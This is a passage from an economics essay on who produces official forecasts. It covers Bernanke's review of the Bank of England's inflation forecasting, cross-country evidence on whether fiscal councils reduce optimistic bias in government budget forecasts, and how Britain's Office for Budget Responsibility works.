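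Bernanke made 12 recommendations, and the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all of them. He wanted better software and models, and regular staff investigations into the causes of large forecast errors. He also wanted the staff to prepare alternative scenarios, including forecasts under different interest-rate paths. This would give the committee something like Svensson's menu, and Bernanke cites Svensson in support. The Bank would publish some of the scenarios and put less emphasis on its central forecast. It would also drop its fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes as shaded bands, because the committee altered their width and tilt with little or no analysis.

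Bernanke did not recommend that the committee publish its own forecast of Bank Rate, as the central banks of Sweden, Norway and New Zealand do, but left the question for later. Publishing one would have removed the problem of assumed interest rates. But he doubted that nine independent members could agree on a path early enough for the staff to use it, and he thought the committee would sometimes not want to give markets such a strong signal.

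He was firmer about the Fed's arrangement of separate forecasts, advising the Bank against it mainly because it would disrupt the long collaboration between the staff and the committee.

### The argument over ownership

Many of the Bank's observers wanted a clearer split. In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected 28 responses and found broad support in principle for a staff forecast. Jack Meaning of Barclays argued that the existing forecast was "caught between two objectives" and served neither the committee's decisions nor the public well. He thought the cleanest solution was to give ownership to the staff. Helen Thomas of the consultancy Blonde Money took up Bernanke's footnote and argued that a forecast could not be both an input and a joint product, so the Bank should have to pick one. Francesca Monti, who had helped develop COMPASS, asked in the title of her essay whether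 it was time to disentangle the two forecasts.

DeAnne Julius, a founding member of the committee, argued on more practical grounds that a staff forecast would free up members' time and make better use of their contacts outside the Bank. She expected this to broaden debate and improve decisions, especially during large shocks.

Bernanke defended joint work on the forecast to the Treasury Committee in May 2024. He said members prepared for the decision by spending several weeks questioning the staff, asking for more analysis and arguing with one another. He also believed from what he had seen that members improved the forecast, though he called that "a testable hypothesis". Romer and Romer had tested it at the Fed and found that the committee did poorly on inflation. But Fed policymakers do not spend weeks working on the forecast with the staff, so that result may not apply to the Bank. A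 proper British test would compare the staff's provisional forecasts with the final versions, but the Bank published only the final ones.

He objected to a split at the Bank, not to staff forecasts in general. He told the MPs that joint work was impractical for the Fed's large and scattered committee, but he thought it both possible and useful for a committee of nine.

The benefits that Bernanke and Julius described are mostly compatible. Members can question the staff for weeks without having the power to change the numbers, and that power is what makes it hard to know whether a forecast is honest. Bernanke's defence of the meetings is convincing. His case for letting members alter the forecast depends on whether their changes make it more accurate, and his only evidence on that was his impression of a single round.

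### The staff proposal

The Bank has since moved partway towards its critics' position. The published forecast is now a projection based on a staff proposal that a majority of the committee accepts as a reasonable baseline, according to its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). A member can therefore accept the baseline while expecting a different outcome.

Since November 2025 the minutes have included a statement by each member, published on the day of the decision. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) had announced this change. Previously, the minutes summarised the majority and minority arguments without attributing them to individuals. Under the new plan the Bank keeps the fan charts for now, but it bases their width on past forecast errors, and the committee describes the balance of risks in words. The staff also give the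 committee a wider range of material, including scenarios and simulations of different interest-rate policies.

These changes make it easier to distinguish a member's view of the economy from the Bank's baseline, but they do less to protect the staff. A majority can still reject a staff proposal, and because the Bank says only that the projection is "based on" the proposal, readers cannot tell how much the committee changed. In January 2026 the staff also answered to one of the people they were forecasting for, because Huw Pill was both the chief economist, with a vote on Bank Rate, and the executive director for monetary analysis, the area that leads the forecasting work. Taylor welcomed the shift of responsibility to the staff but thought that a clean separation was "still some way off".

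The forecast also still assumes that Bank Rate will follow the path implied by market interest rates. Taylor argues that market rates have predicted Bank Rate very poorly over the past 20 years, partly because they include a risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for bearing uncertainty. When the premium is large, the forecast assumes higher rates than investors expect.

Taylor traces recent errors to this. With rates that high, the Bank's model would have shown inflation falling below 2 per cent in the second and third years. The published forecasts had it close to target, which implied a series of boosts to demand to make up the difference. The boosts never came, and from February 2025 to February 2026 the Bank kept revising its inflation forecasts down and its estimates of spare capacity up. Taylor has an interest in this diagnosis, because it supports the lower rates he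 would have voted for had energy prices not jumped in 2026. But it also fits the old complaint that the committee's need to send a signal was distorting the forecasts. He would prefer the staff to produce a path for Bank Rate from a model, as the Swedish central bank's staff do.

### Three scenarios and no forecast

In April 2026, after the conflict with Iran had pushed up energy prices, the Bank published no central forecast. It had last left one out in May 2020, early in the pandemic, when it offered a single "illustrative scenario" instead. This time it offered three scenarios, A, B and C, which differed in the path of energy prices and in how strongly those prices fed through to wages and other prices. Taylor later set them out in a grid and added two of the missing combinations, T and M.

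| Energy prices | Only the model's normal effects | Central judgement on further effects | Stronger further effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow futures markets | A | T | |
| Stay high for longer | | B | M |
| Rise much further | | | C |

T uses the assumptions that the Bank would normally have used for its central forecast, and T's inflation path lies between those of A and B. Because the published scenarios vary energy and wages together, a reader who compares A with C can't tell how much of the difference comes from each.

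Taylor accepted that extreme uncertainty was a good reason for the change and noted that the public reaction was mostly favourable. But he argued that scenarios cannot replace a central forecast. Each scenario is a departure from some baseline, so an error in the baseline affects them all, even if the Bank does not publish that baseline. He added that households and firms need to know what the Bank considers most likely, and that others will tell them if the Bank does not.

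Scenarios also make the forecaster harder to check. David Aikman pointed out in his own essay for Aikman and Barwell's collection that people could at least compare fan charts with what happened over a long period, but that it is unclear how to do this with scenarios. The Bank would not have been wrong if inflation ended up between scenarios A and B, or if it followed scenario C. Taylor suggested giving the public some guidance on how likely the scenarios are, which would help. Bernanke had also recommended letting the committee decide which scenarios to publish, which would let it favour the ones that support its policy.

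### How large were the errors?

The old process had its hardest test between 2021 and 2023. Bernanke compared the Bank's record with those of other central banks and of Consensus Economics, a firm that averages the forecasts of a large panel of private forecasters. The table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, for inflation forecasts one year ahead.

| Forecaster | 2015 to 2019 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
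|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Private forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |

The Bank's errors grew about sevenfold, but so did private forecasters' errors, and the two had a correlation of 0.97. The Bank also forecast growth and unemployment about as well as outsiders did. At the European Central Bank, staff produce forecasts with little or no input from policymakers, and their errors were slightly larger than the Bank of England's in both periods. The two banks were forecasting different economies, so the comparison is weak evidence about which process is better. It does count against the idea that the committee's involvement caused the Bank of England's large errors.

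Bank staff reached a similar conclusion in the January 2026 evaluation. They compared the Bank's forecasts over the past decade with a survey of outside forecasters, two statistical models and COMPASS run without human adjustments. None of these would have done better overall. The staff were evaluating their own institution's forecasts, but they published the code so that others could check their work. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite the recent errors.

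The largest forecast error came in late 2022, when inflation peaked at 11.1 per cent, more than 8 points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021. Staff later reran the old forecast with actual energy prices and found that these explained about half of the error. Other global factors explained most of the rest. Changing who owned the forecast would not have helped the Bank predict in 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine.

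After 2022 the Bank of England's medium-term forecasts of inflation and wage growth were repeatedly too low, and energy and other global shocks cannot fully explain why inflation lasted so long. This could be a form of optimism bias, since a forecast that inflation will soon return to target suits the committee responsible for returning it there. But the Bank also found that its unemployment forecasts had been too high since 2015, which optimism does not easily explain. Private forecasters, who had no such stake in the forecast, made nearly the same inflation errors up to September 2023. A shared misunderstanding of the economy is therefore the more likely explanation, although private forecasters read the Bank's forecasts and may have copied some of its mistakes.

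It is too early to say whether the staff proposal has made forecasts more accurate. The Bank has made only a handful of forecasts this way, none has reached the end of its three-year horizon, and one shock can hide any effect of the new process. In February 2026 the Bank expected inflation of 2.0 per cent in April. It was 2.8 per cent, and energy prices account for almost the whole difference. Even with a longer record, researchers will need the staff's original proposals as well as the published baselines to find out how the committee's changes affect accuracy. The Bank could release the proposals after a delay, as the Fed does with its staff forecasts.

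## Fiscal councils across countries: bias and accuracy with and without them

A finance ministry has a stronger motive to slant its forecasts than a central bank does. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, euro-area governments have agreed to keep their budget deficits within 3 per cent of GDP. Suppose one of them expects growth of 1.2 per cent next year and a deficit of 3.4 per cent. Growth raises tax revenue, so assume that each extra percentage point cuts the deficit by half a point. The government can then lower its forecast deficit to 3 per cent by adding 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 points to its growth forecast.

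| What the government does | Growth forecast | Deficit forecast | Deficit if growth is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its honest forecast | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Raises the growth forecast | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Cuts spending by 0.4 per cent of GDP | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The last row ignores any effect of the cut on growth. Raising the forecast lets the government meet the cap on paper without taking anything from voters. When the deficit turns out to be 3.4 per cent, the government can blame bad luck, and outsiders will find it hard to prove otherwise. Even the Federal Reserve staff, who had no budget to defend, were wrong by more than 0.8 points in more than half of their growth forecasts between 1979 and 2001.

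The half-point figure is realistic. Merola and Pérez (2012), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, estimate that a one-point error in the growth forecast changes the error in the budget forecast by 0.48 points. Beetsma, Busse and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?*, put the effect at about 0.27 points. With the lower estimate, the government would have to overstate growth by 1.5 points, which outsiders would be more likely to notice.

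Many governments have set up fiscal councils partly to prevent this. These are public bodies, independent of the government, that make or check budget forecasts but don't set taxes or spending. The IMF's dataset listed 39 councils at the end of 2016, two-thirds of them founded after 2007 and two-thirds in Europe (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018, *Independent Fiscal Councils*). The IMF now counts 54.

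### How optimistic are governments?

Lars Jonung and Martin Larch argued for independent forecasts in 2006, after finding that budget agencies in the EU systematically overestimated growth. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) reviews this work and notes that the tendency was especially strong in Italy and Germany, with Britain an exception. It also cites a study of budget forecasts from 1991 to 2004 that found them too optimistic in Germany, Italy, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal, but too pessimistic in Britain, Sweden and Finland. Britain and Sweden were not trying to join the euro, so they had less need to appear to meet its conditions. Finland did join, so this motive cannot explain every case.

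Frankel (2011) extended the evidence to official forecasts from 33 countries. On average, the forecasts were too optimistic, and more so at longer horizons.

| Years ahead | Growth forecast too high by (points) | Budget balance forecast too high by (per cent of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The bias was larger in booms, when governments tended to assume that the good times would continue and that they had no need to save. It was also larger in countries subject to the Stability and Growth Pact, which was meant to restrain deficits but seems to have given governments another reason to distort their forecasts.

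Greece was an extreme case of optimistic forecasting. In 2000 its government forecast a deficit below 2 per cent of GDP in one year and below 1 per cent in two, followed by a surplus. The deficit ended up between 4 and 5 per cent. The government still forecast steady progress towards balance every year for the next decade (Frankel and Schreger 2016, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*).

Some of this optimism may have been bad luck, because many of the samples include the 2008 financial crisis, which almost nobody forecast. In the 2016 paper, Frankel and Schreger therefore compared official forecasts with the average private forecast collected by Consensus Economics at about the same time. Private forecasters, who had no budget to justify, faced the same crisis. The table shows average errors, with positive numbers indicating optimism.

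| | Government | Private forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, one year ahead | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Budget balance, two years ahead | 1.06 | 0.58 |
| Growth, one year ahead | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Growth, two years ahead | 1.24 | 1.11 |

Governments were more optimistic than private forecasters in all four rows, by statistically significant margins. But private forecasters' two-year error on growth was about nine-tenths as large as the governments', so most of the governments' error was shared. The governments' extra optimism is clearer in the budget forecasts, although only 12 countries had enough private forecasts for the one-year comparison and 10 for the two-year one.

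Optimism is also less widespread than the older averages suggest. Beetsma, Busse and their colleagues found that the average one-year error in forecasts of the budget balance was close to zero across 27 EU countries from 1999 to 2019. Greece's forecasts were too optimistic by 2 per cent of GDP on average, and Luxembourg's were too pessimistic by 1.75 per cent. Governments were slightly optimistic in the first decade and slightly pessimistic in the second. The sample covers more countries than Frankel and Schreger's and eight more years, most of them during a recovery when budgets tended to beat expectations. Hadzi-Vaskov, Ricci and colleagues, in *Authorities' Fiscal Forecasts in Latin America*, likewise found no general optimism about the budget balance in most of the six countries they studied.

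### Governments over the cap

If the deficit cap causes the bias, the governments most at risk of breaching it should make the most optimistic forecasts. Frankel and Schreger tested this in 2013 on 17 European countries. They measured how much more optimistic euro governments became when their latest deficit was over 3 per cent, compared with governments outside the euro that had equally large deficits but faced no threat of sanctions. They controlled for the state of the economy, the size of the current deficit and shocks that affected all the countries in a given year.

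Euro governments over the 3 per cent deficit limit made forecasts that were more optimistic than the others' by 1.8 per cent of GDP one year ahead (standard error 0.7) and 2.2 per cent two years ahead (standard error 1.0). Euro membership by itself made no clear difference. Before the financial crisis, a euro-area government forecast a deficit above the limit two years ahead only once, although these countries later breached it more often than countries outside the euro. Private forecasters were not similarly reluctant to predict breaches for the same economies.

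This is good evidence of a motive, but less clear evidence that crossing the 3 per cent line matters in itself. When Frankel and Schreger also let the effect of deficit size differ between euro and non-euro countries, the extra optimism from being over the line fell to 0.2 points in forecasts one year ahead. Large deficits and breaches of the cap mostly occur together, so their effects are hard to separate in the regression.

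They then asked whether governments made less optimistic forecasts when an independent institution also published a forecast of the budget balance. No EU country in their data was legally bound to use the independent forecast, so any effect had to come from persuasion or embarrassment. Among euro governments over the cap, those with an independent forecast were less optimistic by 2.7 per cent of GDP one year ahead and 2.8 per cent two years ahead.

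For euro countries in general, the paper reports a reduction in optimism of over 2 per cent. That overstates the effect, because it is the difference between the effect inside the euro area and the effect outside it, where independent forecasts were associated with more optimism. Adding the two coefficients for one-year forecasts (0.96 − 2.27) gives a reduction of about 1.3 points for a euro country with a balanced budget and output on trend.

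Even the corrected estimate is fragile. In the same regression, independent forecasts are associated with more than 4 extra points of optimism two years ahead for countries outside the euro with deficits over 3 per cent, a result Frankel and Schreger could not explain. This part of the study covers only 15 countries, so a few crises can produce estimates like these. The database also lacked a history of each institution's duties, so Frankel and Schreger had to assume that any institution making forecasts in 2010 had done so since it was founded.

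### How outsiders inherit a bias

The European Commission and the OECD also forecast national governments' deficits, and some economists have suggested relying on their forecasts instead of the governments' own. Merola and Pérez compared the spring and autumn forecasts of all three for 15 EU countries from 1999 to 2007. Over the whole sample, they could not distinguish the governments' errors from those of the two international bodies. In election years, the forecasts understated the deficit by an extra 0.44 per cent of GDP on average. This effect was strongest in the governments' forecasts but also appeared in those of the Commission and the OECD.

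Neither body was up for election. Merola and Pérez's explanation is that a government knows more than outsiders about the latest tax receipts, the details of planned measures and what regional governments are spending. Outside forecasters need the government's figures to get this information, but they pick up some of its bias when they use them.

Suppose public data imply a deficit of 3.7 per cent. The government knows of extra revenue worth 0.3 points, so its honest forecast is 3.4, but it publishes 3.0. The Commission cannot tell how much of the 0.7-point gap reflects private information. If it splits the difference, it forecasts 3.35. This is close to the honest forecast only because the Commission has missed half of the private information and accepted half of the bias, and the two errors nearly cancel. In a year with no private information, the same method would make the Commission's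 forecast too optimistic.

The forecasts fit this account. A year ahead, the two outside organisations were at least as accurate as the governments. By the autumn of the year being forecast, when knowledge of actual spending matters most, the governments were more accurate. Governments also belong to both organisations and can discuss the forecasts with the organisations' staff in advance. A national council with a legal right to the ministry's data should find it easier to tell new information from bias, but a council without that right may do no better than the Commission did.

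### Before and after a council

Beetsma, Debrun and their colleagues tested the effect of councils in 27 EU countries by comparing each country's forecasts before and after it had one. This controls for permanent differences between countries, such as a long tradition of honest budgeting in one and creative accounting in another. They also removed effects common to all countries in the same year. They measured bias by the average error, and accuracy by the average size of the errors regardless of direction. The primary balance is the budget balance before interest payments.

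| | Change with a council (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about growth | −0.34 | 0.29 |
| Optimism about the primary balance | −0.74 | 0.53 |
| Size of growth errors | +0.25 | 0.43 |
| Size of primary balance errors | −1.13 | 0.60 |

Only the last estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only by a lenient standard. It is large, at about two-thirds of the average error. The paper's summary is that councils are associated with more accurate and "possibly less optimistic" forecasts. That is fair for budget forecasts, but the main estimates show no clear improvement in either accuracy or optimism for growth forecasts. The smaller budget errors could come from less bias, less scatter or both.

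Councils may improve budget forecasts more than growth forecasts because fewer outsiders forecast the budget. Many banks and institutes forecast growth, and a ministry will look foolish if its forecast is far from theirs. Few outsiders can forecast a country's tax receipts and spending in detail. The comparison with private forecasters fits this explanation, since government forecasts differed more from private ones on the budget than on growth.

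The same regressions linked stronger national budget rules to more optimistic budget forecasts. The 2022 study of EU countries found a weaker link in the same direction. Frankel and Schreger had found the opposite for euro governments over the cap, which were less optimistic when a strong national rule backed the European one. The studies measure rules differently, and it remains unclear whether a national rule restrains a government or gives it another target to meet on paper.

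Beetsma, Busse and their colleagues found that having a council improved the budget outcome relative to the forecast by about 0.6 per cent of GDP. Councils changed too little over time for a before-and-after comparison, so they compared countries with one another, and lasting national differences may account for some of the effect. The average EU forecast was also already slightly too pessimistic at the time, which makes an outcome better than the forecast doubtful evidence of honesty. A council that made such a forecast more pessimistic would have increased its bias.

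### Using the dates when councils began

*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) uses the largest sample, 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. Its method, staggered difference-in-differences, relies on countries having created their councils at different times.

Suppose country A creates a council in 2010, B creates one in 2014 and C never does. The first step in such a design is to measure how A's forecast errors changed after 2010. That change includes anything that made forecasting easier everywhere, so the second step is to measure the change over the same years in countries that still had no council, here B (up to 2014) and C. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an estimate of the effect of A's council.

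| Average size of growth errors | Before 2010 | 2010 to 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a council from 2010 | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| B and C, still without one | 1.8 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Estimated effect of A's council | | | −0.5 |

Then the researcher repeats the exercise for B in 2014. C is now the only good comparison. If A's council takes several years to have its full effect, A's errors will still be falling after 2014, and comparing B with A would understate the effect of B's council. Finally, the researcher averages the estimates for each number of years since a council began, which shows how quickly the effect appears.

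Metz and his co-authors found that errors in growth forecasts shrank within two years of a council's creation, while errors in forecasts of government revenue and spending took four to five years to shrink. They suggest that a council gradually changes a government's behaviour, because ministers learn that someone will examine their numbers every year. Forecasts that have become more accurate may still be biased towards optimism.

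The subtraction is valid only if A's errors would have changed as much as those in B and C without a council. Researchers can check whether the errors moved together before A created its council, but not whether they would have continued to do so. If A created its council because a crisis had just produced enormous errors, its errors would probably have shrunk by more than those of calmer countries anyway.

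Metz's *Independent fiscal institution and macro-fiscal Forecasts* (2026), a separate study of France, partly addresses this problem. France created its High Council of Public Finance in 2013, and the government's forecasts improved afterwards. Metz compared them with the IMF's and the Commission's forecasts of France for the same years. If France had merely become easier to forecast, all three sets of forecasts should have improved equally.

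The government's spending forecasts improved by about half a percentage point more than the outsiders' did. Metz found no effect specific to the council for growth, revenue or the overall balance. If the outsiders take some of their figures from the government, as Merola and Pérez argue, their forecasts would have improved too, and the comparison would understate the council's effect. Even so, the French result on growth is a reason not to assume that the average effect across 55 countries applies to each of them.

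### Chile's expert panels

Chile goes further than most countries by requiring its government to use estimates from outside experts. Its budget rule applies to the structural balance, which is what the budget balance would be if the economy were producing its trend output and copper were selling at its long-run price. Copper matters because it provides a large and volatile share of government revenue. Panels of the outside experts supply the estimates used for both benchmarks.

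In an example with invented numbers, the rule requires a structural balance of zero. Output is 2 per cent above trend, which brings in temporary revenue worth 0.4 per cent of GDP. Copper sells for $4 a pound, and each dollar of the price brings the government revenue worth 1.5 per cent of GDP. If the experts estimate the long-run price at $3, one dollar of the current price is temporary and the government has to save the revenue from it.

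| Long-run copper price | Temporary copper revenue | Temporary revenue from high output | Surplus the government must run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00, set by the experts | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| $3.80, if the minister could choose | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A finance minister who raised a single number could spend another 1.2 per cent of GDP without breaking the rule. Raising the estimate of trend output would have a similar effect, because less of the revenue would count as temporary. Economists disagree about trend output even years afterwards, so nobody could easily show that the minister had cheated. Europe's rules also use structural balances, and Frankel and Schreger warn that a government that misses its target can say the shortfall was only cyclical.

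They credit the Chilean system, which they date to 2000, with keeping budget forecasts from becoming too optimistic, even in booms. They think it may also explain why Chile ran a surplus in the boom of 2000 to 2008, when many other countries did not. The average errors in their 2016 paper, which are for the budget balance one year ahead, allow a rough check. Positive numbers again mean optimism.

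| | Government | Private forecasters | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | −0.86 | −0.94 | 15 |
| Canada | −0.86 | −0.82 | 19 |
| Germany | −0.31 | −0.17 | 14 |
| France | 0.43 | 0.19 | 15 |
| Italy | 0.73 | 0.30 | 15 |

The Chilean government's forecasts were too pessimistic by an average of 0.86 per cent of GDP, but private forecasters were too pessimistic as well, presumably because the copper boom surprised everyone. The negative average is therefore due more to luck than to the panels. Comparing government forecasts with private ones is more useful. Chile's were close to the private forecasts, while Italy's were much more optimistic. Canada, which also uses independent forecasts, resembles Chile. But the German government was slightly more pessimistic than private forecasters without any such panels, so a country can avoid this bias in other ways.

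The panels also leave the ministry to make part of the forecast, including growth for the coming year. The Chilean government's forecasts of that growth were too optimistic by 0.35 points on average, compared with 0.09 for private forecasters. With 14 forecasts the difference could be chance, but we would expect to find bias here if the panels had removed it from the rest of the forecast.

Chile also shows how hard it is to code these arrangements for a statistical study. The IMF's 2016 dataset dates Chile's fiscal council to 2014. A researcher who relied on that date would count the panels' first 14 years as years without independent forecasting, and would find little change after 2014.

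### What else could explain the improvement?

Frankel and Schreger acknowledge that a country that values honest forecasts is both less likely to distort them and more likely to set up a council. Comparing each country with its own past removes constant differences between countries, but it doesn't account for changes in how much a government values honest forecasts. For example, a new government that wants to restore its reputation may order honest forecasts and create a council in the same year.

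Greece set up its parliamentary budget office in 2010, just after its gross initial underestimate of the 2009 deficit had alarmed investors. Its forecasts could have improved afterwards because of the office, because foreign lenders were now checking its figures, or because the worst of the shock had passed. Removing the average effect of each year does not separate these explanations, since the crisis hit some countries much harder than others.

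Most of the newer European councils exist because of EU law. Directives and treaties from 2011 to 2013 required governments to have independent bodies monitor their compliance with budget rules, and euro-area governments also had to have an independent body produce or endorse their growth forecasts. This reduces the problem of self-selection, because governments that did not want a council had to create one anyway. But the EU also tightened its supervision of national budgets in those years. From 2011 it required governments to submit their plans in April instead of the autumn, so that the Commission could press for changes before the budget. The earlier date should have made forecasts for the following year less accurate, while the added pressure may have made them more careful. A study that compares forecasts before and after these years cannot easily separate the council's effect from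 these two effects.

Comparing councils that countries chose with those the EU imposed would help, but Beetsma, Debrun and their colleagues had too few cases when they tried in 2018. They also could not establish whether legal independence or a protected budget made a council more effective. Some of the newer councils seemed to lack money and staff, but the main estimates distinguish only between having a council and not having one. They could therefore show an average effect of zero even if a few councils were excellent and many were weak.

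Better forecasts also don't necessarily lead to better budgets, because a government can accept an unbiased forecast of a large deficit and still run that deficit. Marcano, Sánchez and Puente (2024), in *¿Los consejos fiscales inciden en la gestión de las finanzas públicas nacionales?*, compared countries with and without councils and found no significant effect on fiscal management in most of their estimates.

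I find the evidence for accuracy stronger than the evidence for honesty.

### Making a forecast or endorsing one

Most euro-area governments write their own growth forecast and have an independent body endorse it, though they could let that body write the forecast instead. In the example at the start of this section, the honest growth forecast was 1.2 per cent and the government needed 2.0 to meet the deficit cap. Suppose the council will endorse anything from 0.7 to 1.7. The government submits 1.7, which lowers its deficit forecast from 3.4 to 3.15 per cent. It then has to remove only another 0.15 points, perhaps with an optimistic estimate of tax receipts. If the council's range extends to 2.0, the government can meet the cap with the endorsed growth forecast alone. Honest growth forecasts miss by a percentage point often enough that the council would struggle to call 2.0 implausible.

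Beetsma, Busse and their colleagues prefer councils to make the forecast themselves. They argue that a council is reluctant to reject a government's forecast, which leaves the government room to choose one at the top of the range. A council that writes the forecast has no reason to do this, and it builds expertise that it can use in its other work.

However, making a forecast takes more staff than checking one, and a small council that writes its own may have to rely so heavily on the ministry's information that it also adopts the ministry's bias. Having the council endorse the ministry's forecast instead keeps the forecaster separate from the examiner. If the council writes the forecast, someone else has to check it.

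The studies offer little evidence on whether a council should produce the economic forecast or assess it. The 2022 paper groups the two kinds together. For the combined group, the budget outcome improved relative to the forecast by 0.2 per cent of GDP, which is within the margin of error. For councils with a high media profile, the improvement was 0.5 per cent of GDP and statistically significant. Publicity may therefore matter more than the formal task, though newspapers may cover councils more in countries where voters already care about the budget.

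The French council only gives opinions, and Metz found an effect on forecasts of spending but not of growth. The institutions that Frankel and Schreger studied made their own budget forecasts, which governments could ignore, and the estimated effects were large but unreliable. Chile's government must use its experts' numbers, and Britain's must use its council's. Budgets in Belgium and the Netherlands have long had to use forecasts from independent bodies. These countries differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their forecast errors to show which arrangement is best.

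Councils' duties vary widely, and the European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025) lists them by country. Councils that endorse government forecasts sometimes object to them. In the EU IFIs' *European Fiscal Monitor Summer 2026* (2026), a survey of the EU's councils, only 54 per cent rated their government's short-term inflation forecast plausible, a sharp fall that the survey links to the conflict in the Middle East. A council can more easily reject a forecast that events have made outdated than one that is half a point too optimistic.

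## The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility: an independent body writes the official forecast

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's fiscal council, writes the official forecasts of the economy and the public finances rather than just endorsing the government's. The Treasury wrote these forecasts until 2010, when George Osborne set up the OBR soon after becoming chancellor (finance minister). Parliament gave it a basis in law in 2011.

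Under Gordon Brown, chancellor from 1997 to 2007, the Treasury repeatedly forecast smaller deficits than the country ended up with. Robert Chote, the OBR's first chair, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026) that the worst optimism was in less visible judgments, above all how much tax banks and other financial firms would pay. The growth forecasts were less of a problem because anyone could compare them with other forecasts. The OBR's 2013 *Forecast evaluation report* says the forecast was contracted out to replace "politically motivated wishful thinking" with professional judgment. That aim concerns honesty more than accuracy, and Chote saw no reason to expect the OBR to forecast growth better than anyone else, because all forecasters use much the same public data.

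### How a budget round works

The OBR makes a five-year forecast twice a year. The chancellor must give it ten weeks' notice before a Budget. Its economists first forecast growth, earnings, inflation and interest rates under existing policy. Analysts in the tax authority, the welfare department and elsewhere use those figures to forecast each tax and benefit. The OBR questions these forecasts and decides which numbers to accept. The Treasury receives the resulting "pre-measures" forecast in private.

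The Treasury then drafts tax and spending measures. The OBR scrutinises the cost or yield of each one, estimates what the package will do to the wider economy, and forecasts again. On Budget day it publishes both forecasts and judges whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules. The main rule now requires the current budget, which leaves out investment, to be in surplus in 2029–30. The margin by which the forecast meets the rule is called headroom.

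The table follows one round with invented numbers, in billions of pounds.

| Step | Change | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Previous forecast | | 20 |
| The OBR expects lower productivity | −16 | 4 |
| The OBR expects higher earnings | +6 | 10 |
| The Treasury proposes a tax rise it thinks will raise 8, and the OBR says 6 | +6 | 16 |
| The tax rise slows the economy slightly | −1 | 15 |

The chancellor made the only policy decision here, but the OBR's revised view of productivity changed the headroom by twice as much as the Treasury hoped to raise.

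### Protections and dependencies

The three members of the Budget Responsibility Committee run the OBR and are responsible for its judgments. The chancellor nominates them, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee can veto any appointment or dismissal. The OBR also has a legal right to whatever government information it reasonably needs, and can require officials to explain it, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). Without access to the government's data, an outside forecaster may copy the government's bias, as the European Commission's forecasts of national deficits showed.

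Ministers have tested the OBR's independence at least once. Correspondence showed that the chief secretary, the chancellor's deputy, had asked for changes to an OBR report that were not factual corrections. In the Treasury Committee's *Reviewing the Office for Budget Responsibility report* (2016), the committee's chairman said this looked like a minister "trying to lean on the OBR", though he thought it had done little or no damage.

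The OBR depends on the government for money and labour. It has about 54 staff, compared with about 2,000 at the Treasury, and in Chote's time it relied on the equivalent of another 125 full-time staff in other departments. Chote regards this reliance as a strength, since the people who administer a tax know it best. The OBR's budget comes out of the Treasury's allocation. Richard Hughes, who succeeded Chote, told MPs that he had always had enough money and could have complained to them if he had not. Neither he nor the MPs could have reversed a cut. Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026), in *The OBR*, want Parliament to set the budget instead. Their think tank, the Resolution Foundation, counts only five fiscal councils in the OECD, including the OBR, that have to negotiate for money as government departments do.

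The third dependency affects the forecast more, because the OBR has to take the government's stated policy as given. For example, governments have repeatedly said that fuel duty will rise with inflation and then frozen it. The OBR must include the rise in its central forecast, though it also publishes what would happen without it. A chancellor who can no longer inflate the growth forecast can still promise tight spending four years from now and have the OBR count the savings. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) criticises the debt rule because a government can meet it with promises it never keeps.

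In the past few years the OBR has gained an explicit right to replace departments' spending plans with its own estimate of what current policy will cost. Hughes considers this essential to a credible forecast. Chote is wary because spending in years four and five is a political choice ministers haven't yet made, and guessing it would draw the OBR into politics. Both arguments have merit, but a forecast that always includes the fuel duty rise is a poor guide to future borrowing. Publishing an alternative forecast beside it is a sensible compromise.

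The OBR and the chancellor depend on each other. Chote noted that the OBR's forecast is official but not legally binding, so a chancellor could reject it and publish a different view. In practice, the chancellor would have to explain that decision to investors as well as to Parliament.

### More accurate than the Treasury?

In 2023 the OBR reviewed the 27 forecasts it had made since 2010. Hughes, who commissioned the review, told MPs that the OBR had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury in the first three years of each forecast, but less accurate in years four and five. In an answer to Parliament reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government mentioned only that the OBR's growth and borrowing forecasts had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's.

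The comparison is rough because the two bodies forecast different periods. Hughes, who worked at the Treasury in the 2000s, recalled that growth was easy to forecast then because it was always about 2.5 per cent. The OBR has had to forecast through a pandemic and an energy crisis. An earlier comparison was less favourable to the OBR, but it was even less informative because it set a single forecast against two decades of them. Conway, in *OBR*, pointed out that the OBR's first year-ahead growth forecast missed by 1.4 percentage points, against an average of 1.3 for the Treasury since 1990.

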